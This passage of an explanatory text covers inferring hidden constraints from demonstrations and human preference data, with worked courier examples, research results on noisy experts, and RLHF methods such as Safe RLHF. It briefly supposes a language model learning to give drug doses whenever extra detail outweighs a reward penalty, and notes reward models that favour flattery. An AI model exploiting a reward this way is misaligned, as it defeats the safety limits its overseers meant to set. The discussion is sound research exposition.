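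Other methods try to infer the reward and the rule together. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits the expert's apparent reward into a part for the task and a leftover part that doesn't depend on the task. The leftover part serves as a constraint on new tasks. The two parts are added together, so the predicted trips are the same whichever part contains a dislike of the park. The program therefore needs some further principle for assigning it to one part or the other.

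Comparing experts with different aims can help tell a rule from a preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2026 paper that sorts experts into groups, assumes that the reward depends on known features with unknown weights. Its program estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type of expert, adjusts each type's weights to fit, runs its greedy search for bans, and repeats these steps. In the main test, half of the simulated experts liked walking on grass and half liked rocks. Neither group crossed the water, and the rock-lovers also avoided grass. The grass-lovers did cross the grass, so the program could infer that it was allowed.

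Separating the two types made surprisingly little difference to the bans. When the program treated all the experts as one type, the share of forbidden tiles it found fell by 2 percentage points, and the share of its bans that were false rose from 13 to 14 per cent. Both changes are small compared with the variation between sets of demonstrations. The difference is probably small because neither version can ban a tile that any expert has crossed, so neither could ban the grass.

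The method also requires the user to specify the number of expert types in advance, and it can't infer soft constraints. According to the paper, if the threshold is too low, the program will mark tiles that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. Variety among the experts helps only if at least one of them wants to go to the place in question, because a cobbled street will look closed if every courier in town hates cobblestones.

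### Rules that depend on the menu

In the 1990s, the economist Amartya Sen drew attention to rules that no fixed list of forbidden options can express. For example, a guest may like cake but think it rude to take the largest slice. When offered a small, a medium and a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. If someone else takes the large slice first, the guest takes the small one.

A fixed ban on the medium slice can't explain both choices, because the guest takes it from the full plate but refuses it when only the small slice is left beside it. A fixed penalty can't explain them either, because the medium slice would have to be worth more than the small one on the first occasion and less on the second. The guest is consistent in wanting as much cake as good manners allow. Economists often treat such a reversal as a sign of inconsistency, because they expect the best of three options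 to remain the best when one of the others is removed.

An observer who describes each slice only by its size would probably treat the second choice as a mistake. To find the real rule, the observer must also describe how each slice compares with the others on the plate, so that a rule can forbid taking "the largest one left". In a Markov decision process, the state would have to record which slices remain. The guest's rule is then an ordinary hard constraint, and the methods for finding hard constraints apply. But the observer has to think of the right description first.

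### Changing the stakes and the menu

An observer can separate these explanations by arranging new choices. Suppose the guest has taken the medium slice from the full plate. The large slice may be banned because the host promised it to someone else. It may carry a penalty because it has walnuts on it, which the guest dislikes but will eat if hungry enough. Or the guest may be following the rule against taking the largest slice.

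| What changes | Ban on the large slice | Penalty on the large slice | Never take the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest is very hungry | Medium | Large | Medium |
| Someone removes the large slice | Medium | Medium | Small |
| Someone adds an extra-large slice | Extra-large | Extra-large | Large |

Making the guest hungrier reveals the penalty, and removing the large slice reveals the rule about manners. Adding an extra-large slice also tests that rule, because the guest should now take the large slice they refused before. If they do, this rules out a preference for middling portions, which would have kept them with the medium slice.

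An observer can also measure the courier's penalty for taking the park by increasing that route's advantage. If the courier refuses the park when it is 2 points better than the main road but takes it when it is 5 points better, the penalty lies between 2 and 5. Trying 3.5 next would halve the range. If the courier refuses every time, the observer learns only that the penalty is larger than the biggest gain offered. No number of refusals can prove that a ban is absolute, but a penalty larger than any gain the courier could encounter at work is a ban for most practical purposes.

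Refusing a large gain is also stronger evidence of a rule than refusing a small one when the expert is a little erratic. Suppose the courier has only routes A and C and follows the softmax model with β = 1. A courier with a 2.5-point dislike of the park would refuse a 2-point gain 62 per cent of the time, so five refusals favour a ban over this dislike by about 11 to 1. The same courier would refuse a 5-point gain only 8 per cent of the time, so a single refusal favours the ban by about 13 to 1.

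Raising the stakes for one delivery may not separate a dislike from an allowance, because a courier with some allowance left will use it on that delivery. Raising them for every delivery will, as the doubled savings showed. Making a delivery urgent can also trigger an exception to a rule. If the park keeper lets through anyone carrying medicine, a courier who crosses the park with a box of insulin looks like someone who dislikes crossing but will do it for a large enough gain. Offering the same courier a large bonus to deliver a box of shoes would show whether the reason for crossing mattered or only the size of the gain.

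Even a clear result doesn't show whether the courier was following a rule or a preference in the everyday sense. A vegetarian may refuse meat whatever the alternative, which looks like a ban in the data but applies to nobody else. A driver who parks illegally whenever the trip is worth the fine treats a law as a penalty. The observer has to watch other people to find out whether a limit comes from the place or the person. Malik and colleagues note that many constraints are part of the environment and apply to every agent in it, as a speed limit applies to all vehicles. If other couriers ride through the park whenever it saves them a minute, the park is probably open and this courier has their own reason for staying out.

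## How an expert's mistakes create false rules

The courier might also stay out of the park by mistake, rather than because of a ban, an allowance or a dislike, as in the cases so far. If the park is open and the courier takes the main road anyway, route A is still a better option that the courier did not take. An observer who trusts the courier's competence will explain the choice by inferring a rule that doesn't exist.

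How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistake. In the table, the park is open in every row except the last.

| What is really happening | What the observer wrongly concludes | Would more trips by the same courier help? |
|---|---|---|
| The courier slips now and then | The park is closed | Yes |
| The courier has never heard of the park path | The park is closed | No |
| The courier settled on the main road years ago | The park is closed | Only if something disrupts the habit |
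| The courier can't ride the park's steep path well | The park is closed to everyone | No, but trips by a stronger rider would |
| The courier judges routes by their first street, and the park route starts uphill | The park is closed, and perhaps other routes that start uphill | No, they make the observer more confident |
| The park is closed, but the courier sometimes cuts through | The park is open | Only if the observer allows for violations |

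An observer who relies on strict deduction will take the first random slip as proof of a ban. But at β = 1, a courier who is free to ride anywhere uses the park on 88 per cent of trips, so the next recording will probably show the courier riding through it. An expert who always makes the best permitted choice couldn't have produced both recordings, so the observer at least learns that the courier doesn't always do so.

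Not knowing about an option leaves no such trace. A courier who has never heard of the park path chooses between the main road and the tunnel, as does a courier who is banned from the park. Both are equally likely to produce any given record of trips, so an observer can't tell them apart, however many trips the record contains. An observer who starts out thinking that ignorance is five times as probable as a ban should still think so after a thousand trips.

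Habit can also create a false rule, and so can settling for the first acceptable option. A disruption can expose either one. When roadworks close the main road, the courier has to look for another route and may well go through the park.

If the courier lacks a skill that the route requires, the observer's score is wrong for that courier. Route A may be worth 3 points only to someone who can ride up a steep gravel path without getting off. The missing skill is a real reason for this courier to stay out of the park, but the observer shouldn't pass it on to other couriers as a rule.

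Systematic bias causes the most trouble for methods that allow only for random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people depart from rationality in regular ways, and that an observer who expects random errors is misled when someone repeats the same poor choice. As one example, they cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer can correct for such a bias only after working out how strong it is in each situation. Researchers have done this for a few specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, by inferring the bias and the person's preferences together.

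An expert who sometimes breaks the rule causes the opposite error. Many methods require the inferred rule to permit every demonstration, so they will reject a park ban after a single trip through the park, and a longer record is more likely to contain such a trip. If the observer instead assumes that a courier under a ban ignores it on 5 per cent of trips, then at β = 1, four trips along the main road and one along route A would favour a ban over no rule by about 229 to 1. Gaurav and colleagues suggest soft constraints, which can serve the same purpose.

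### How reliable the expert has to be

The softmax model uses a single number, β, to account for all of the expert's errors, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on it. The table shows how strongly five independent trips along the main road favour each ban over no rule.

| β | Park ban | Tunnel ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 710 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 1 | 41,550 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
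| 2 | 531 million to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the evidence for a park ban nearly 60 times weaker, but it strengthens the evidence for a tunnel ban, because a less reliable courier would use the tunnel more often if it were open. At β = 0, choices are random, so a trip that skips the park is exactly as informative as one that skips the tunnel, and it makes no difference whether the skipped route was better than the one taken.

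Suppose the observer initially puts the odds of a park ban at 1 to 100. After five independent trips along C, the probability of a ban is 99.8 per cent if β is 1, but only about 88 per cent if β is 0.5.

The observer can't safely estimate β from the same five trips, because an unreliable courier with no rule and a reliable courier with a rule may both take the main road. A better estimate would come from how often the courier picks the best route on deliveries where the observer already knows what the rules allow. Even that estimate may not apply elsewhere, since a courier who picks almost perfect routes in their own neighbourhood may know little about the other side of town.

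### When five trips count as one

Habit can weaken the evidence even more than a low β. If all five trips reflect a single habit, together they favour a ban by only about 8.4 to 1, the same as one trip. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, the probability of a ban is then about 8 per cent. Treating the trips as independent would instead give odds of about 415 to 1 in favour of a ban. The recordings are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the observer assumes different things about how the courier chooses.

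Even a small chance of habit limits what repetition can prove. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the courier is simply repeating the first day's choice. The trips along C then favour a park ban over no rule by these amounts:

| Trips, all along C | If every choice is certainly fresh | With a 1% chance of habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 4,953 to 1 | 312 to 1 |
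| 5 | 41,550 to 1 | 244 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 billion to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |

The evidence in the last column is strongest at four trips and then weakens. With β = 1 and only the park closed, a courier who chose afresh each day would take the tunnel on 27 per cent of trips. Such a courier would very rarely make twenty identical trips, so a streak that long suggests habit, and the observer can learn from a habit only about the day it began. A closed tunnel could also explain the streak, but an observer who considers only two possibilities, a park ban or no rule, will miss that explanation.

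The same problem affects recordings made up of thousands of small steps. A recording of a robot's movements may include 50,000 steps, but if the person guiding the robot always steers it round a table on the left, those steps might contain only one decision about the table.

### Allowing for a known margin of error

An observer who knows how large the expert's mistakes can be may still be able to prove that a rule exists. Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration costs at most a fraction δ more than the cheapest permitted option. If the demonstration costs c and the cheapest permitted option costs c*, then

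c ≤ (1 + δ) c*,  so  c* ≥ c / (1 + δ)

Any option that costs less than c/(1 + δ) costs less than every permitted option, so it must break a rule. If c is 100 and δ is 0.25, the cutoff is 80. An option that costs 78 must be forbidden, but one that costs 85 may be a permitted option that the expert missed. If the expert's choice could cost twice as much as necessary, δ is 1 and the cutoff falls to 50. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn very little when δ is large.

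The correction tends to exclude the most precise evidence. An observer can best locate a forbidden place by changing a single point of the expert's path, but a change that small rarely saves much. With δ at 0.25, it would have to cut the cost of the whole trip by more than 20 per cent to count as evidence. Larger changes can save that much, but they locate the forbidden place less precisely.

Applying the margin separately to each part of a trip doesn't solve this. An expert whose total cost is within 25 per cent of the best possible may have incurred all of the extra cost on one short stretch. The bound applies to the whole trip, so the observer has to compare total costs.

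Chou and colleagues also tried replacing the cutoff with a sliding scale. They recorded people steering a simulated car around an orange box and between trees. If the human's path cost c, the program treated any path that cost less than 0.9c as certainly forbidden. Between 0.9c and c, the probability that a path costing c′ was forbidden fell in a straight line from 1 to 0:

P(forbidden) = 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / 0.1c

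A path that cost 0.95c therefore had a probability of 0.5. Each cell of the map also had a probability of being forbidden, rather than a yes or no. The probabilities of the cells along a path with a probability of 0.5 had to add up to at least 0.5. This let the program learn something from doubtful paths without treating them as proof.

The resulting map had a higher error than the maps from the researchers' other experiments, which they expected because some of the labels would be wrong. The program can still wrongly mark a cell as certainly forbidden only within a limited distance of the true region, but that limit is very loose here because it is as far as the car could travel in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest path. The sliding scale was also an assumption, and a driver who sometimes wastes 20 per cent would make even the "certain" labels unreliable.

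### What happens when researchers add mistakes

Kim and colleagues repeated their speed-limit and position-limit tests on a simulated four-legged robot after adding random noise to every action the experts took. The program no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the policy it learned earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

The method can improve on its expert because, for any constraint it considers, it caps the planner's cost at the expert's. The expert's behaviour always meets that limit, so the planner can copy the expert if it finds nothing better. The proof therefore requires the expert to be safe but not necessarily optimal, which Kim and colleagues say they hadn't realised until an anonymous reviewer pointed it out.

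The noise in this test was independent at each step, so the experts never repeated a mistake for the same reason.

Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn different constraints from a poor expert, ones that make the expert's behaviour optimal. They haven't tested this, but it seems likely given how the method works. If the expert overlooked a better permitted policy, the planner will eventually propose it, and the program will have to forbid it to reproduce the expert's behaviour. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because a program can learn a false rule and still do well on the original task.

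*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) provides the best evidence that an expert's modest mistakes needn't ruin the inferred rule. Papadimitriou and Li simulated a robot arm whose gripper had to stay on the permitted side of two flat boundaries. A planner calculated the best path using a simplified model of the arm. A controller then steered the arm towards each planned point but only got it close, so the actual path was no longer optimal. The inference program still located the boundaries well from the actual paths, even when it had only one path.

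The researchers gave the program a lot of help, though. They specified that the boundaries were flat, which rules out most of the false rules that could explain an odd path, and chose starting points that would bring the arm into contact with the boundaries. In a separate two-dimensional task, they added noise to the recorded positions. One of the ten runs that used a single demonstration put a boundary in the wrong place, and using ten demonstrations generally gave better results, as we would expect when the errors are random.

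The method looks for boundaries that come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions, and the remaining mismatch, called the *residual*, also serves as a warning sign. The residual was higher for the arm's actual paths than for the planned ones. Zhang and colleagues saw the same warning sign with BlockedAnt, the robot whose limit their method misplaced. Their method found the limit exactly for a quadcopter and almost exactly for a swimming robot.

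A large residual means that no rule of the assumed form explains the behaviour well, but the residual can be small even when the expert isn't fully competent. If a courier doesn't know about the park path but otherwise rides perfectly, a park ban will explain every trip, and the residual will be close to zero.

### When the demonstrations break the rule

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested experts who break the rule they are supposed to reveal. They made the expert in HalfCheetah, the simulated runner with a position limit, take random actions so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained a violation. They then trained four kinds of program on each set.

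As the share of bad demonstrations rose, the learned policies broke the true rule more often and collected less reward before doing so. This particularly affected two of the programs, an imitation method and a simple classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the planner's. A version of Malik and colleagues' alternating method was affected least, but it also got much worse when 80 per cent of the demonstrations were bad.

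In the benchmark's main test of HalfCheetah, where no demonstration broke the rule, the policy from the method that held up best still violated it in 40 per cent of runs. The imitation method and the fourth program, VICRL, had no violations in that test.

The random actions probably also made the demonstrations less efficient, so the test doesn't separate the effect of rule-breaking from that of ordinary clumsiness. A deliberate rule-breaker might mislead the programs differently. If a courier cuts through the park only when running late, all the violations will occur on trips where the park saves the most time, which are the trips from which the observer can learn the most about a ban.

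Even the benchmark's clean demonstrations come from imperfect experts. Liu and colleagues trained these expert programs using the true rule, but they don't guarantee that the programs behave optimally. On some of the easier tasks, programs that had to infer the rule did better than the experts they learned from.

Randomness in the world can look like an expert's mistakes in a recording, but it has a different effect. Liu and colleagues added noise to the simulated robots' movements and found that most methods worked well until the noise was fairly large. With moderate noise, two of the methods learned stricter rules and committed fewer violations. Gaurav and colleagues also found that a little slipperiness in a grid world improved the constraints their program learned, while too much made them worse. This may be because small accidents show the observer how the expert behaves in places the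 expert would otherwise never have visited.

### Experts who can't see the whole map

An expert can make the best choice at every moment and still take a poor route. Suppose a courier who is new to town rides down an alley, finds a wall at the end and has to turn back. A complete map would show many better routes, but the courier couldn't have known about the wall. An observer who assumes the courier had a complete map could wrongly infer rules against all of those routes.

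In *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) model this kind of expert. Their demonstrator can see in every direction but not through obstacles. It plans the shortest path to the goal around the obstacles it has seen so far, starts along it, and replans as more of the map comes into view. The researchers prove that this demonstrator changes its plan only at the corner or end of an obstacle, so the observer needs to check only the decisions made there.

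At each of these points, the program checks whether the demonstrator's next move made sense given what the demonstrator had seen by then. To judge a new path, the program searches for an arrangement of walls that would leave the path clear and still explain every decision. If it finds one, the path is possibly safe. If it proves that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe. If the search runs out of time, the path remains undecided.

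Knuth and colleagues tested this on the plan of a house, in a scenario where a medical team has a recording of an earlier team's route but no map. The program classified 100 possible paths in each of 50 trials. On average, it labeled 64 as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and left 22 undecided. Only about 5 of the 14 possibly safe paths were clear.

Most of the possibly safe paths were therefore blocked. Knuth and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a robot can try one and turn back if it meets a wall. That works for walls, but with an invisible rule the robot might find out about the ban only after breaking it.

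The guarantee that a path is unsafe also depends on a detailed model of the expert. The observer has to know where the expert stopped to look, what it could see from there, and that it remembered everything and always chose the shortest path it knew of. The walls also have to be straight-sided and touch the expert's path where it turns. A human courier would satisfy few of these conditions, but the observer should still compare the chosen route only with those the courier could have known about at the time.

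### Can behaviour alone separate aims from mistakes?

All of these corrections require the observer to know something about how the expert goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of watching can provide this knowledge. They describe a person using two unknowns: a reward R, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

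p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that produces π from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. This is a more serious problem than the usual ambiguity in reward inference, because watching the person in more environments may not solve it.

The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, but the simplest ones turn out to be useless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applied to the courier, their argument gives three very short ones:

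- The courier wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The courier wants to do exactly what the courier does, and is perfectly good at it.
- The courier wants to avoid doing exactly what the courier does, and is perfectly bad at it.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the courier's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three useless explanations is only a few instructions longer than that description. A realistic explanation must also specify the courier's biases and how strong they are in each situation, so it will probably be longer. A preference for simplicity would then favour the useless explanations.

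We can't even use simplicity to tell whether the courier wants something or its opposite. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The mistake could do a lot of harm. If any reward is possible, then whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, under some reward the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

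The same argument applies to hidden rules, even if the observer knows the reward. If a planner takes both the scores and a rule as inputs, then for any rule, including no rule, some planner produces exactly the trips the courier made. For example, the same trips fit a competent courier who is banned from parks and one who is allowed in parks but overlooks them.

This conclusion can be disputed, partly because the argument about simplicity is not a complete proof. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some artificial languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. They rely on the idea of a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely. Their claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, supported by examples of how complicated human bias is and by the failure of past attempts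 to find a simple theory of it.

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a useful approximation in many cases, but object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal may not have wanted to fail. Another idea is to treat apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. They think this would be extremely difficult and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

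The strongest reply is that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them would let a program infer the rest from data. On this view, inference is still possible despite their result, but the observer needs some information beyond the recorded choices.

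Constraint inference already relies on assumptions like these about the planner, including a value for β, a limit of 25 per cent on wasted cost, and the belief that the courier knows every street. The recordings can sometimes disprove such an assumption, for example when a supposedly perfect courier takes different routes for the same job. Since they can't confirm it, the observer should look for other evidence.

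### Checks an observer can make

The simplest way to tell a rule from random mistakes is to check whether the better options the expert passed over have something in common, since a rule should exclude the same kind of option every time. Suppose half of the better routes in the city go through a park, and the observer finds ten that the courier passed over, all through parks. If the courier's misses had nothing to do with parks, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024.

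That figure is misleading if the observer noticed the parks only after looking for a pattern. With 100 unrelated features to choose from, each present in half of the better options, the chance that at least one will appear in all ten by luck is about 9 per cent. The observer should use some of the trips to pick a feature and the others to test it. Even a real pattern may not come from a rule, since a courier whose map leaves out park paths would produce the same one.

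The observer can look for similar options that lack the suspicious feature to help tell a rule from a mistake. Suppose a churchyard path opened last year that saves as much time as the park path and is just as steep. If the courier uses it, the courier notices new shortcuts, can ride up steep paths and isn't stuck in an old habit, so most of the innocent explanations for avoiding the park become much weaker. If the courier also misses the churchyard path, the observer has little reason to suspect a rule about parks. The observer can set up comparisons like this deliberately by changing the stakes or the available options, as with the slices of cake.

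Other experts can help if they decide independently. If five couriers each take the main road once, their trips could provide as much evidence as five fresh choices by one courier, or 41,550 to 1 at β = 1. If all five follow the same navigation app, the evidence falls to about 8.4 to 1. Couriers from rival firms who use different maps would be more informative than five people trained by the same manager. Agreement between them would make personal habits, gaps in knowledge and lack of skill less plausible explanations, but it wouldn't rule out a bias that most people share, such as an exaggerated dislike of starting uphill.

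In the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, learning from ten tasks together removed most of the false walls. This only indirectly supports comparing experts, because those walls came from too few demonstrations, not from the experts' mistakes. If ten experts all overlooked the same corridor, comparing them would still leave a false wall across it.

Finally, the observer can ask. If a courier replies "What path?", the observer learns that the courier didn't know about it, which even a thousand recorded trips could not show. Answers about motives are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing the opposing argument, and in which question order affected what people said about their values. People also tend to overlook their own biases. A courier who has never thought about the park may invent a reason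 on the spot, especially if the observer has just suggested one, and a courier who sometimes breaks a ban has a reason not to mention it.

So it is better to begin with questions of fact, such as which ways across town the courier knows and how long each takes. If the courier lists the park path and gives the right time for it, the observer can ask why they don't use it, without mentioning a rule. If the courier says the keeper locks the gate at six, the observer can check the gate.

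## The same inference in learning from human feedback

Companies that train language models also infer what people want from the choices people make, usually between two pieces of text. A *rater* reads a question and two answers, and picks the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

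Sometimes a rater rejects an answer that is better on a known measure, such as completeness. That answer is a forgone better option, like the courier's route through the park, and an unstated rule might explain the rejection.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

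P(rater picks a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

This is the softmax choice model with only two options and with β absorbed into the scores. The chance of picking each answer depends only on the gap between the scores. An answer that leads by 1 point is picked 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 2.2 points, 90 per cent. The gap equals the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking a to the chance of picking b. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

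Inferring rules is in one way easier here than in the courier's town. The rater had both answers on the screen, so the observer doesn't have to guess which options were open or simulate where they would have led. A courier may not know that a path exists, but a rater knows about both answers, even after only skimming one.

This inference is harder with human feedback because nobody has agreed on the known reward. The courier's routes came with scores, but completeness is only one of the things that make an answer good, and two answers usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include that assumption, and treats every difference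 between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

The choices also come from many raters, who may follow different rules or none.

### Raters who reject drug doses

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers to medical questions, and one answer in each pair is clearly more complete. In some pairs, the more complete answer also gives a drug dose.

| | Raters pick the more complete answer | Log-odds of picking it |
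|---|---|---|
| It gives no dose | 9 times in 10 | +2.2 |
| It gives a dose | 1 time in 10 | −2.2 |

The dose shifts the log-odds by about 4.4. In Bradley–Terry terms, the extra completeness is worth 2.2 points and the dose costs 4.4.

The pairs without doses make this look like a rule. They show that the raters notice completeness and want it, so neither indifference nor a general dislike of long answers can explain the rejections. Careless raters would have picked each answer about half the time in both rows. Something that comes with the dose reverses their choice.

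The size of the shift is uncertain when there are few pairs. With ten pairs of each kind, an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 7.3. With a hundred of each in the same proportions, it narrows to between 3.5 and 5.3. Ruling out the rival explanations requires different comparisons, which more pairs of the same kinds won't provide.

| Rival explanation | A comparison that would test it |
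|---|---|
| The doses are wrong | Answers whose doses a pharmacist has checked |
| Answers with doses also contain more jargon | Two copies of one answer, with and without the dose |
| The user didn't want a dose | Questions that ask for one |
| The raters dislike doses but would accept one for enough extra detail | Pairs with a much larger gap in completeness |

The raters' employer may also have told them to reject doses. That would be a real rule, but it would reflect the employer's policy rather than the raters' own views.

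Comparing two copies of one answer is like changing a single point on the courier's route, but a single change is much easier to make in text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) ran a similar check on length. It regenerated the lower-quality outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, then had annotators judge 300 of the new pairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests proposed explanations of a reward model's scores by intervening on the answers in both directions. Such a test can show that including doses lowers an answer's score, but not why the raters rejected answers that included them.

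We can also ask the raters for their reasons. In an example from the 2024 paper *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them. If raters give accuracy as a reason for their choices but never mention doses, we should suspect that the doses are wrong.

### What a single score does to a rule

A reward model with a single score can represent a ban only as a penalty, by subtracting points. Suppose an answer that gives a dose has three times the usual lead in completeness, worth 6.6 points. Subtracting 4.4 points for the dose leaves it 2.2 points ahead, and the model predicts that raters will pick it 9 times in 10. Raters following a ban would still reject it. A language model trained on this score could learn to give doses whenever it can add enough other detail to outweigh the penalty.

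Averaging over raters can hide the ban even when most of them follow it. Suppose nine raters in ten never accept an answer that gives a dose and the tenth doesn't mind. They would pick the more complete answer about 1 time in 10, as in the table. If its lead in completeness tripled, they would still pick it about 1 time in 10, because the nine would still reject any answer with a dose. The reward model predicts that they would pick it 9 times in 10. An observer could discover the split by knowing which rater made each choice, but not from a table that pools the choices.

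### Asking about harm separately

One remedy is to ask two questions about each pair. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. They trained a reward model r on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model c on the harm judgements. The language model then has to

maximise E[r(x, y)]  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

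where x is the question, y is the answer, and d is a limit that the engineers choose. This is the same form as the constrained problem for the courier, but here raters supply the cost directly and nobody has to infer it from rejected options.

The two questions separate some of the explanations for rejecting doses. A rater who marks the answer with the dose as both more helpful and more harmful has told us that it was a forgone better option, and that they might reject it because of the harm. A rater who marks it as less helpful probably thinks the dose is wrong or irrelevant. If we had only asked which answer was better, both raters would have chosen the one without the dose.

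Helpfulness and safety seem to be different judgements. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a related dataset, an answer's helpfulness score was not significantly correlated with whether people had labelled it safe.

The training still uses a penalty. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the program turns the limit into a single objective,

E[r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)]

and adjusts λ as it trains. If the answers are too harmful on average, λ rises until harm costs more than it gains. This is better than a fixed penalty of 4.4, because the program can raise the price when the temptation grows. But the limit applies only to the average. If an answer with a dose has a cost of 1, every other answer has a cost of 0, and d is 0.01, the model may give a dose in one answer out of a hundred. It may also exceed the limit after training if users ask more tempting questions than those it trained on.

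*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

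None of this helps with a rule nobody thought to ask about. A separate question about harm may catch doses, but it would miss a rule against naming a competitor's product. A single harm score also combines different kinds of harm, so the model could offset more doses with fewer insults.

### Saying how much worse an option is

A plain comparison records which option the rater preferred, but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, add this information to infer constraints for robots. A person sorts recorded trips into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. The program then subtracts a *margin* m from the preferred trip's side of the formula:

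P(trip i preferred to trip j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) − m))

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the average rewards per step. With β at 1 and no margin, a gap of 2.2 between them makes the preference 90 per cent likely. With a margin of 3, the gap has to be 5.2. The program therefore has to assign a larger penalty to whatever made the very bad trips so bad.

The program is given the ordinary reward, as in most constraint inference. For each feature, it infers an on/off switch for whether the feature is a constraint and a weight for the size of its penalty. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. A version without the switches wrongly penalized two other features. With the switches, the program identified the two real constraints, and its estimates of the penalties improved after the person said that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the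 gap between good and bad.

Papadimitriou and Brown also compared their new method with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues on two simulated robots that had to stop short of a hidden line. The true lines were at positions 8 and 10. The new method's typical error was about 0.3 units for one robot and 0.4 for the other, while the older method was off by about 8 and 10 units because it put the line near where the robots started. The new method was also six to seven times faster, since it doesn't have to plan a new policy for every candidate rule. However, it had an advantage in evidence, because it learned from 100 good trips and 100 that the researchers had labelled bad, while the older method learned from 200 good trips, some of which broke the rule.

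For drug doses, raters could separate unacceptable answers from merely poor ones. This would make the penalty larger and probably closer to what the raters meant, but Papadimitriou and Brown penalize even the worst violations rather than ban them.

### Raters without a settled view

So far we have assumed that raters have a view to reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't, especially on questions about values. It cites a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever is on their minds, so a change of wording can change their answer.

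Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters therefore didn't just add random noise that cancels out. An observer could infer one rule from all the raters and a different rule from the consistent ones.

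Consistency isn't enough either. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could be perfectly consistent, so a repeat test would not reveal that they were answering different questions. If half of our medical raters think "better" means "more useful to a doctor" and the other half think it means "safer for a patient", the 4.4-point shift describes neither group.

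Biases can carry over from ratings into reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, although researchers had been working on these for years. They also found that the scores depended on the order of the answers and favoured the styles of particular language models. A method that infers rules from these scores could easily report "prefer the longer answer" as something people value.

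### Turning comparisons into written rules

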